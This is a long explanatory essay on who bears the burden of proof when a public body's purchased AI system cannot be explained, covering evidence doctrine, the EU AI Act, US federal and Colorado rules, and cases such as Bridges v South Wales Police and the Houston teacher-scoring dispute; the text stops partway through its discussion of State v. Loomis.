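# Who carries the burden of proof when a purchased AI system cannot be explained

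## Burden of proof and the kinds of unexplained AI system

Burden of proof is the legal duty to establish a disputed fact. The party with that duty loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question. This is often the case when a public body or company has bought its artificial intelligence (AI) from someone else, because many purchased systems score, rank or recommend in ways that neither the seller nor the purchaser can fully explain. Someone must still decide disputes over whether such a system is accurate or treats people equally, and the result may depend more on which side had to prove its case than on the system itself.

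Suppose a city pays a reseller for a tool that ranks housing-benefit claims to show its fraud team which to check first. The reseller built the tool on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, like the large language models behind the leading chat assistants. Six months later, three parties write to the city. An applicant whose payments stopped during a check wants proof that the tool did not select her because of her disability. The city's auditor wants proof that the tool selects claims fairly across the whole caseload. A company that lost the bid for the contract wants to know how the city satisfied itself that the winning tool was fair. The city can show each of them the ranking, but neither it nor the reseller can explain why any claim is ranked where it is.

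Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is in a similar position. It is testing an AI model that picks out claims for review under Universal Credit, a state benefit, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department says that staff will make all the decisions, but researchers warn that some claimants could lose out. A month earlier, a member of parliament had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals officials upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic (a trait, such as race or disability, that discrimination law covers). The department answered that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). Both statements can be true, since a review is not yet a fraud investigation. But the answer gave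 no rates by protected characteristic, which are the first figures an applicant or auditor would need.

### What the burden decides

Lawyers have long used "burden of proof" for two separate duties. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker of a fact, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The burden of production is only the duty to put forward some evidence on a point. The U.S. Supreme Court had to choose between these meanings in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), which involved two disputes over benefits. The Department of Labor followed a "true doubt" rule, under which a claimant won whenever the evidence on each side was equally strong. The rule had helped two claimants win benefits: Andrew Ondecko, a disabled coal miner, and the widow of Michael Santoro, who died of nerve cancer soon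 after a work injury. The Court threw the rule out by six votes to three. A federal statute gives the burden of proof to "the proponent of a rule or order", and the majority read this as the burden of persuasion. A person asking for benefits would therefore lose on the same evenly balanced evidence that had been enough to win under the old rule.

*Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) is even closer to a controlled experiment. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a disabled pupil in Maryland, disputed his school district's education plan for him. According to the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, an administrative judge put the burden of persuasion on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district and sent the case back. This time the judge found the evidence evenly balanced, and the parents won, according to Quimbee's case summary. The Supreme Court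 returned the burden to the parents because they were the side seeking relief. The parents had argued that children would be more likely to get a proper education if schools had to defend their plans. The Court accepted that schools might then put more resources into plans and evidence, but found nothing in the statute on whether the money should be spent that way. Anyone who wants AI sellers to carry the burden can make the same argument about incentives, but the Court's answer suggests that American judges will first look for a decision by the legislature.

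The standard of proof is separate from the burden and sets how sure the decision-maker must be. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts ask whether a fact is more probable than not. Suppose *p* is a judge's estimate of the probability that the city's tool discriminates. If the applicant carries the burden of persuasion, she wins only when *p* is above 0.5. If the city carries it, she also wins when *p* is exactly 0.5. Who carries the burden matters more when evidence is thin, because a judge with little evidence has no good reason to move away from 0.5, and because a party who must produce evidence and brings none loses before anyone estimates *p*. The judge also cannot treat a fact as partly proved. In *In re B (Children)*, a child-protection case that the House of Lords decided in 2008, Lord Hoffmann described "a binary system in which the only values are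 0 and 1". If the party with the burden fails to prove a fact, the court treats it as not having happened.

The burden of production shifts between the parties more easily. Michigan Courts' *Burdens of Proof/Persuasion and Production*, a guide for judges, describes the usual pattern. The plaintiff must ultimately prove her claim, but a defendant who raises his own defence must produce evidence for it, and the plaintiff must then respond with evidence of her own.

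A rebuttable presumption also shifts work to the opponent. It treats a fact as proved once a party has shown certain other facts, unless the opponent disproves it. Ondecko benefited from one. Because he had black lung disease and had spent at least ten years in the mines, the law presumed that the mines had caused it. American lawyers disagree about how much the opponent must do. On the Thayer theory (the "bursting bubble"), the opponent need only produce some contrary evidence, whereas on the rival Morgan theory the opponent also takes on the burden of persuasion. If a law presumed unfairness wherever a city had kept no test records, then under Thayer's theory the city might rebut the presumption with a short test summary from the reseller, and the applicant would again have to prove her case. Under Morgan's, the city would have to convince the judge that the tool was fair.

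### Three situations behind "we can't explain it"

A secret system is one that someone could explain further but will not, usually citing trade secrets. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) describes an Idaho agency that refused to disclose its formula for allocating benefits, saying it was a vendor's trade secret. The remedy is disclosure, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. Confidentiality can matter to sellers, one of whom told Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (*Disclosure or Marketing?*, 2026) that anything it wrote for a government could reach competitors through a public-records request.

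Disclosure helps much less with a technically opaque system, whose individual outputs even its developer cannot fully explain. A court could order the developer to hand over every numerical weight in the frontier model and still not learn why it ranked one housing claim above another. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) draws on Jenna Burrell's 2016 work to separate opacity that lies in the user from opacity that lies in the system. A benefits officer who cannot read code faces the first kind, which an engineer could remove. The second kind arises because a machine-learning system forms its own model of the patterns in its data, and no engineer can fully remove it. The buyer's remaining options are to test the outputs, restrict what staff may do with them, or buy a simpler system.

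Often a system is unexplained because the buyer never asked for an explanation, which is the least excusable case. Employees of seven American cities described how this happens in interviews for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024). Staff could often buy cheap tools on a government purchasing card, or "piggyback" on a contract that another government had already signed. Either way, they skipped the tender and usually accepted the vendor's terms without negotiating. Ordinary software reviews did not help much, since reviewers checked security and ease of set-up but typically not whether the system's predictions were valid. Kim and Kesari also found few relevant provisions in AI contracts. Of the 3,771 provisions they classified, from 215 contracts in California, Florida and Utah, 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. *Human-AI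 Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) finds that buyers leave decisions about the system's behaviour to the supplier even where a tender covers how staff will work with the AI. A comparatively cheap remedy is for buyers to ask their questions before signing and make the answers binding.

The city's tool could easily combine all three. Its buyers may have asked nothing, the reseller may be keeping its instructions to the model secret, and the model may be impossible to explain fully. A vendor has some reason to present secrecy as a technical limit, because a technical limit sounds like nobody's fault. A buyer can test that excuse by asking who, if anyone, could answer the question with full access and a month to work on it.

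### Explaining a system and showing that it works

Even a willing vendor may provide the wrong kind of information. A general account of how a model works covers its design, its training data and what its makers optimised it to do. An explanation of one decision would show why the applicant's claim came fourteenth. Software can generate such explanations, but they are not always faithful to the model. Evidence of performance consists of counts, such as how many of the highest-ranked claims turned out to be fraudulent and how often the tool flagged honest tenants in each group.

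Those counts can be made without seeing inside the system. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used 168,550 student records from an Ontario college to study a system that predicts which students will drop out. The study tested six methods of correcting the system's results for fairness, without opening or retraining the underlying model, and measured which groups bore which errors. The corrections moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities, and two of them favoured groups that were already ahead. The study covered one college and simulated the purchasing constraints, so its particular results may not hold elsewhere.

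Failure can also be detected without an explanation. Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud wrongly accused more than 34,000 people between 2013 and 2015, and Kim and Kesari put its false-positive rate at 93%. Checking the accusations against the facts is enough to reveal such a record. A tool that ranked claims alphabetically, on the other hand, would be fully explainable but useless. So a system can perform well, and a buyer can have evidence that it does, even when both kinds of explanation are missing. That evidence may satisfy the auditor, but it will not satisfy the applicant, because it describes average performance and she asked about her own claim.

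### Who knows what along the supply chain

The developer, the company that trained the underlying model, knows the most about the training data and general tests. It usually publishes some of this in a system card, which describes the model's training, tests, known risks and limits. It probably knows nothing about housing benefit in this city.

The vendor, called a bidder while it competes for the contract, is whoever sells the system to the buyer. It may be the developer, a reseller or a firm that built a product on the model. A reseller knows its own instructions and settings but often cannot see inside the underlying model either. Vendors who build on other companies' models told Kuehnert and colleagues that they could not disclose training data or model internals because they had no access to them. Vendors also do not reliably report what they could find out themselves. Kuehnert and colleagues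 examined 39 completed "FactSheets", a 23-question form that a coalition of American state and local governments gives to AI vendors. In 21 of them, the vendor gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a performance measure.

The buyer, or deployer, is the public body or company that purchases and uses the system. It has the case files and the outcome of each case, which neither company upstream has, but it seldom knows much else. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) reports that Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent open-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied both the algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Most had no record even of the problem the model was supposed to solve.

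The affected person, whom the system helps to make decisions about, comes last in the chain. In the colleges that McConvey and colleagues describe, students live with errors they can neither see nor contest. The housing applicant knows her own circumstances better than anyone, but she may not know that a tool ranked her claim. If a court gives her the burden of persuasion, that burden falls on the person with the least access to evidence.

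### The four occasions for proof

People demand proof at four points in the life of a purchase. When the buyer awards the contract, bidders must convince the evaluators, and a rejected bidder may demand that the buyer justify its choice. Before the system is used, an auditor or regulator may want evidence that the developer and the buyer have done their tests. Later, a person affected by a decision may challenge it and ask for reasons. Finally, someone may sue for discrimination or injury.

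Strictly speaking, only courts and tribunals apply a burden of proof. A tender panel applies a looser standard, under which a bidder who shows nothing may lose only a few marks. But if nobody demands test records when the contract is awarded, they will probably not exist when the applicant sues. The problem is worse when a buyer must sign before getting access to the system, as the cities in *Legacy Procurement Practices* had to do with systems behind vendors' paywalls. Several employees regretted the terms once harms had appeared.

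### Buying a system as making policy

The losing bidder's letter to the city, like the applicant's, can raise questions of public policy. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that much of the policy gets made in the purchase. Their leading example is COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool that Wisconsin judges consulted when sentencing. Eric Loomis challenged its use and asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case. The federal government's lawyer conceded that the role of gender in such assessments was "a serious constitutional question", but urged the Court not to hear the case, partly because it was unclear how COMPAS took gender into account. The Court declined it. Wisconsin said that the tool compared each offender with a norming group of the same gender, but Mulligan and Bamberger could find no sign that the state had ever deliberated about this. All the evidence they had indicated that the state left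 the matter to the vendor.

The city's tool contains choices of the same kind. Someone had to decide whether "risk" means proven fraud or any overpayment, and how many honest tenants the city will check to catch one dishonest one. If a council settled these points in a written rule, everyone would recognise the rule as policy. When the city buys a product with these choices built in, American law mostly treats it as an ordinary purchase. Federal agencies need not invite public comment on contracts as they must on many rules, and generally only losing competitors, not applicants, may challenge an award.

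Mulligan and Bamberger would have agencies treat such purchases as policymaking, with expert advice, public participation and recorded reasons, at least where a design choice limits what officials can do later or settles a question of values. The obvious objection is delay, since cities use price thresholds to avoid a full review of every small purchase. But price is a poor guide to how much policy a product contains. Palantir, a data-analysis company, for example, gave New Orleans its predictive-policing technology for free. If the city had to justify its tool's design choices before signing, it would carry the burden of production from the start, and the applicant would have a record to use in her challenge.

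## What the developer and the buyer must each show before use

Few laws require a city to justify its choice of tool before it signs the contract. More require evidence before staff start using the system, but they divide the burden of providing it between seller and buyer very differently. The European Union puts most of it on the seller, under rules that will not apply to benefits tools until December 2027. The US federal government and British equality law put it on the agency that uses the system, and a British court has already ruled against a police force that relied on its supplier's assurances.

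### What the seller must show under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it keeps a regulated product (such as a lift or a medical device) safe, or because its use is listed in Annex III. That annex includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

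The city's tool is a borderline case of a high-risk system. It only picks claims for checking, and the reseller could argue that staff make every decision about eligibility. But the applicant's payments stopped during her check, which is hard to distinguish from a reduced benefit. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk unless they profile people, and ranking claimants by their risk of fraud is profiling. The European Commission issued draft guidelines on classification in 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Until the guidelines are final, a cautious city would assume that its tool is high-risk.

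The Act places most of the duties for a high-risk system on its "provider", meaning a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. In the benefits example, the provider is the reseller. The frontier model's developer has separate duties.

Under Article 9, the reseller must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the tool against measures and thresholds it set in advance. The Act lets the reseller choose the thresholds, so two competing tools could both pass with quite different error rates. Under Article 10, the datasets the reseller uses for training and testing must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the reseller must examine them for biases that could lead to discrimination. These data requirements suit a company that trains its own model on past benefit claims better than they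 suit the reseller, which has probably never seen the frontier model's training data.

Article 11 is the closest the Act comes to imposing a burden of proof. The reseller must draw up technical documentation "in such a way as to demonstrate" that the tool complies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept that phrase. But the documentation is for regulators, and Article 11 gives the city no right to see it. Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain it through the regulator if they need it for their work, so an applicant who suspects discrimination might do best to complain to one of them.

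The city receives instructions for use with the tool. *Article 13*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The instructions must state the tool's accuracy, its known risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Interpreting an output is easier than explaining it. If the instructions stated that three in ten claims with a given score had turned out to be fraudulent, a benefits officer could interpret the score without knowing why a particular claim received it. The instructions need to describe the tool's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". A technically opaque tool can therefore probably satisfy Article 13, but its seller must disclose its error rates.

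Finally, the reseller of a benefits tool must check it against all these requirements, a step the Act calls conformity assessment. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, currently involve outside certifiers. The reseller would review its own evidence, declare that the tool complies and register it in an EU database. It risks a fine if the declaration is false, but it need not show the full test results to anyone outside the company unless a regulator asks questions.

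### What the buyer must show, and when it takes on the seller's duties

The city's own duties mostly concern how it runs the tool. The European Commission's *Article 26*, part of an online guide to the Act, sets them out. The city must follow the instructions for use, put competent staff in charge of oversight, and make sure the input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must tell claimants that it is using the tool on them. If it has reason to think the tool poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and alert the reseller and the regulator. If it finds the reseller never registered the tool, it may not use it.

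The city must also keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, and longer if the tool's purpose requires it. The applicant in the example wrote six months after the purchase, when a city that kept logs only for the minimum period might have started deleting them.

None of this requires the city to show that the tool works. The European Commission's *Article 27* goes somewhat further, requiring public bodies to assess how most kinds of listed system will affect fundamental rights before first using them. The city would describe how and how often it will use the tool, which groups the tool is likely to affect, what harm they might suffer, how staff will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong. It would draw on the reseller's instructions to describe the risks, then send the results to the regulator. Article 27 sets no pass mark, so a city that recorded a serious risk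 to disabled tenants, along with a procedure for complaints, would have met its requirements.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, and that national authorities may demand a more rigorous assessment. They cannot demand more of providers, because the EU has fully harmonised providers' duties. If that is right, a country that wants more proof about purchased AI will have to ask its own public bodies for it.

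A buyer can also take on the seller's duties, perhaps without meaning to. Under Article 25, a buyer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. If the city had subscribed to a general chat assistant instead of using the reseller, and had instructed the assistant to rank housing claims, the city would be responsible for the risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment of a product it knew almost nothing about.

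Under the 2026 amendments, the company that first sold the assistant would have to give the city enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe the known limitations and "failure modes", and allow targeted access for testing. If it refused, it would risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. But it owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that customers may not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough to leave the city with all of a provider's duties and no right to the evidence it needs.

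The reseller is in a better position because a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the provider the specific information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully. The amended Article exempts free open-source components but not general-purpose models, even open ones.

Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must also give documentation to every firm that builds on those models, whether or not the resulting system is high-risk. Annex XII, which EU-OSHA (2024) describes as technical documentation for "downstream providers", lists contents that include the model's architecture, its acceptable uses, and the type and origin of its training data. It doesn't list bias test results, and the developer may protect its trade secrets. Article 53 doesn't require the developer to give documentation directly to a city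 that buys a finished tool.

### When the EU duties apply

Of these duties, only those under Article 53 apply today. They took effect with the rest of the chapter on general-purpose models, on the date given in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before that date because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready.

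| Duty | Who owes it | Date for a benefits tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for firms that build on a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Developer | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Risk management, data checks, technical documentation and instructions (Articles 9–13) | Reseller, as provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Help for companies that become providers or build on a supplied model (Article 25) | Original provider or model supplier | 2 December 2027 |
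| Oversight, logs and the rights assessment (Articles 26–27) | City | 2 December 2027 |
| The same high-risk duties, for a tool on the market before that date whose design has not changed significantly | Reseller and city | 2 August 2030 |

For systems that are high-risk because of product-safety law, the requirements apply from 2 August 2028. The amendments did not postpone the article on conformity assessment, but there is little to assess until the requirements apply.

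The 2030 date matters most to public buyers. Whether it applies depends on when the reseller sold the first copy of that type and model, according to the recitals (the explanatory preamble) of the European Union's amending regulation. If that sale was in November 2027, a city could buy another copy in 2029 and the technical documentation might not exist until August 2030. Resellers therefore have a reason to launch early. But they may find the extra time hard to keep, because any significant change to the design ends it, and replacing the underlying frontier model with a newer one could well count as such a change.

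### US federal agencies test what they buy

Congress has passed no equivalent of the AI Act. The main rules for federal agencies are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), an Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum known as M-25-21. Companion memoranda cover purchasing (M-25-22) and what agencies should ask of language-model vendors (M-26-04).

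M-25-21 applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. A system stays in this category even if a human oversees it. But an agency with a fraud-ranking tool could argue that it bases its decisions on the investigation that follows, not on the ranking. The memorandum presumes that some uses are high-impact. As with a rebuttable presumption in law, an official who disagrees must give reasons, but these go in writing to the agency's own chief AI officer.

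An agency must test high-impact AI before deployment, in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world. If it cannot see the code, model or data, it must find another method. The memorandum suggests querying the system and observing the outputs, or sending test data to the vendor and getting the results back. Querying the system gives the agency its own figures. If the vendor runs the test instead, the agency has to rely on the vendor, which could adjust the system to suit the test cases or report the best of several runs. The agency can partly protect itself by withholding the known outcomes of the test cases and scoring the results itself.

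The agency must also complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system looks for gaps, and a named official then signs to accept the risk. The assessment must include a summary of the data used to design and train the system. The memorandum suggests no alternative for this summary if the agency cannot see the data. A reseller often could not supply it, so the agency would have to rely on whatever the developer has published, record that it does not know, or seek a waiver.

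The chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year, and normally publish a summary with the reasons. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer approves them, but the agency must still follow the minimum practices where practicable.

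Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that they were following the minimum practices. An agency must now "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not comply. On paper, this clearly puts the burden on the agency, which loses the tool if it lacks the evidence. But the agency judges its own compliance under OMB's supervision, and the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so an applicant cannot sue the agency for skipping a test. The memorandum also does not apply to cities.

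### Colorado's retreat and the frontier-model laws

State law might fill that gap, as Colorado's nearly did. Its 2024 AI Act would have required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Companies that followed the Act's rules on records and assessments would have received a rebuttable presumption that they had taken such care. The Act never took effect, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that drops the affirmative duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

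The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* mainly requires disclosure. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, homes, loans and public benefits, and its main duties begin on 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay their start. The law counts anyone who sells such a tool as a developer, so the reseller would be one. The company behind the frontier model would not count as one if it did not know that its model was part of the tool.

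The reseller would have to tell the buyer the tool's intended uses, the categories of training data "to the extent known", its known limitations, and how to use and monitor it. It may withhold trade secrets. The law does not require it to run any tests. A company that has never measured its error rates for disabled claimants has no known limitation to report, so this rule may discourage testing. The buyer must tell people that it uses the tool, give them certain information after an adverse decision, and keep records for three years. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and complying with the new law is no defence.

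The city's tool may fall outside the law. The law's definition of a consequential decision excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", and then gives examples that end with controls "required under state or federal law". This exclusion could be read to cover every fraud tool, or only the checks required by statute. Under the narrower reading, the law would still apply to a city that chose to rank its claims.

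Two other state laws require frontier developers to publish safety information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also report its intended uses, its restrictions and their assessment of catastrophic risks. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. A city can reasonably rely on the stated uses and restrictions, which may show that the developer never meant its model to rank benefit claims. But the risk assessments need not cover errors in benefit checks, because they concern disasters, which under SB 53 means single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

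### Why South Wales Police lost without proof of bias

Britain relies on an older and broader law, the public sector equality duty. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. An authority must consider these needs before it adopts a policy and keep considering them afterwards, and it cannot delegate the duty to a supplier. The Court of Appeal applied the duty to a purchased system in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020).

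South Wales Police used NeoFace Watch, software from NEC, to scan crowds and compare faces with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner, complained that the cameras had captured him in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest in March 2018. He lost in the High Court, but the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three points: the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on watchlists and where to place cameras, its data-protection assessment was deficient, and it had breached the equality duty.

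Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, explained that face-matching software can make more mistakes about groups that its training data underrepresent. He could not say whether NeoFace had this problem because he did not know what was in its training data. NEC's witness said the company had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and on a wide range of ethnicities, but NEC would not disclose the details because it considered them commercially confidential.

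In the force's own figures for one set of 290 alerts, 82% of those about women were false, compared with 66% of those about men. The officer who reviewed them said he had seen no bias. The court gave this little weight, partly because the force automatically deleted the image of anyone who did not trigger an alert. The force therefore did not know how many women, or how many people from each ethnic group, had walked past the cameras, and could not work out how often the software wrongly flagged members of any group.

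Bridges argued that the force had failed to investigate whether NeoFace was biased. He did not have to prove that it was, and the court did not find that it was. The judges agreed that the force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. They understood why NEC wanted to protect its secrets, but this did not help the force carry out its own duty. Bridges had the burden of persuasion on the force's failure, but once he had shown a credible risk of bias, the force needed evidence of its enquiries and had too little.

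The court did not ban the technology, and under its ruling an authority that investigates properly, finds a disparity and decides for good reasons to continue may still have had due regard to equality. The police later commissioned the kind of evidence that had been missing. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested NEC's software for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police and published its results in 2023. At the match threshold the forces were using, it found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups, but at lower thresholds the software produced more false matches for Black people.

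In December 2025 the Home Office released the laboratory's results for another system, which searches the Police National Database for faces from crime-scene images. At one setting, the false-positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, and for Black women it was 9.9%. The Guardian reported that police chiefs had raised the match threshold to reduce the bias, but reversed the change when forces complained of getting fewer leads. Although this was a different product, testing its outputs revealed the kind of bias that NEC's assurances could never have ruled out. The reversal also shows that a test achieves little if the buyer can choose a more convenient setting afterwards.

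### The benefits tool under each regime

| Regime | What the reseller or developer must show | What the buyer must show | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, from December 2027 | The reseller documents its tests, gives the city instructions and declares compliance; the developer documents the model | An assessment of the effect on claimants' rights, plus oversight and logs | Regulators can fine the reseller or take the tool off the market |
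| US federal, if an agency had bought the tool | Whatever the contract requires | Its own tests, an impact assessment and a signature accepting the risk | The agency must stop using the tool unless it has a waiver |
| Colorado, from January 2027, if the law covers fraud tools | The reseller discloses intended uses and known limitations | Notices to claimants and three years of records | The attorney general can sue, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |
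| UK | Whatever the contract requires | Its own enquiry into possible bias | A court can declare the use unlawful |

### Whether the duties fall on those with the knowledge

Under the EU's division of work, the developer describes the model, the reseller tests the product and the city considers its own residents. The reseller has the main duty to test for bias against disabled tenants, but the city holds the case files needed for that test and has no clear duty to use them.

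The 2026 amendments partly deal with this. A new Article 4a, which already applies, allows buyers as well as providers to process sensitive data, such as health records, to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must also restrict access, keep records and delete the data afterwards. However, the European Union added that this permission "does not create any obligation" for the buyer to look for bias. Another condition forbids anyone to pass the data to other parties. On its face, that stops the city from sending the reseller a file of claims labelled by disability, which the reseller would need for its own test.

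The American memorandum and the British duty put the work on the public body, but neither gives that body a right to learn what the seller knows. The public body can still measure errors from the outputs, but it cannot easily discover which weaknesses the developer has already found or whether the model has recently changed. Article 25 of the AI Act is stronger on this point because it obliges the original provider to disclose known failure modes to a company that takes over its duties. It would be more useful if ordinary buyers had the same right and sellers could not opt out.

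For now, the best arrangement is probably for the reseller to let the city run the tool on the city's past claims. The city would count the errors for disabled tenants and for other tenants, and give the reseller only the totals. Sensitive records would stay with the city, and the reseller would not have to reveal its instructions to the model. None of these laws expressly requires a reseller to agree. But a British city that bought the tool after a refusal, without making any other enquiry, would repeat the mistake South Wales Police made with NEC.

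## Giving reasons to the people the system decides about

In many countries, the city must tell the applicant why it stopped her payments. An American city may not take away a benefit to which someone is entitled without giving them notice and a chance to respond. The Supreme Court applied this rule to welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but statutes often require them. For example, a housing-benefit claimant can ask her council for a written statement of reasons. EU law adds rights to information about automated decisions.

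These duties fall mainly on whoever makes the decision. The city cannot meet them by forwarding the applicant's letter to the reseller, which has no power over her benefit and usually no duty to justify stopping it. Reasons should also let her find mistakes. If the city writes only that its supplier's software ranked her claim fourteenth, she cannot identify an error to correct. The city may not be able to add much. *Outsourced & Automated* (Fergusson, 2023) reports that AI vendors routinely use trade-secret law and contract terms to withhold information that agencies would need to correct errors. When a buyer cannot explain a decision for that reason, courts have to decide whether the buyer or the affected person bears the consequences.

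### Secret scores and due process

Houston's school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system licensed from the software company SAS. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas explains that SAS compared the growth in test scores of each teacher's students with the statewide average. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorted the resulting index into five bands. A teacher at −1.99 was "below" average and a teacher at −2.01 was "well below", although the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between the two. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

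The teachers' union and several teachers sued. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to take someone's property, which can include a secure job, without due process of law. In that part of the country, a teacher facing dismissal must be told the cause in enough detail to show any error. SAS would not reveal its code to the teachers or even to the district, which never audited the scores. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores, and the teachers' expert also failed to do so, despite having much more access than any teacher would. The district would not promptly correct even a known mistake, because SAS would have had to re-run the analysis for every teacher at the district's expense, and other teachers' scores might have changed.

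Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith relied on an older case in which the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. A general description of the laboratory's methods had not been enough. Smith decided that the teachers also needed a way to test their own results. The district argued that the Constitution did not entitle them to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed, but answered that those secrets did not allow the district to violate its employees' rights. If a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

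This is about as clear a rejection of the vendor excuse as American law offers, but its force is limited because Smith only refused to throw out the claim before trial, and no trial followed. The district settled in October 2017 (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). According to the union's parent organisation, the AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers could not independently test or challenge.

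Smith also rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims, including that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. He wrote that governments may use "blunt tools", even ones that produce only marginal results. The teachers could therefore go to trial over having no means of checking the scores, but not over the scores being poor evidence of good teaching.

Smith used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data. A technically opaque tool could, in principle, pass that test. If the city had saved the exact model, the reseller's instructions, the settings and all the claims in that batch, an independent expert could run the ranking again and see whether the applicant still came fourteenth. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the expert might need to run it many times. But Smith also listed the equations,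 decision rules and assumptions among the things needed to stop the scores from remaining a "black box". A court that took the list literally would not accept a successful re-run.

Idaho also lost on the quality of its tool. Its Medicaid programme set care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities using a formula that the state refused to disclose, calling it a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, federal courts first blocked budget cuts because the state's notices did not properly explain them. The claimants' lawyers then challenged the formula itself, which they could do only because they had won access to it. Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, who represented the claimants, later said that the state had thrown out two-thirds of its historical records as faulty and built the formula from the rest. In 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill ruled that the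 tool was unreliable enough to violate due process, and the state later settled and agreed to develop a new one.

### Why Wisconsin allowed a secret score

The Wisconsin Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The judge had mentioned Eric Loomis's high-risk scores from COMPAS when sentencing him to six years in prison. The developer would not disclose how the tool weighed its factors. Loomis argued unsuccessfully that he could not challenge the accuracy of scores he could not examine.

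The court reasoned that Loomis could check what went into COMPAS, since the tool used his own answers to a questionnaire and his public criminal record. It also found that the scores had not decided his sentence. The judge had given other reasons, and said later that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

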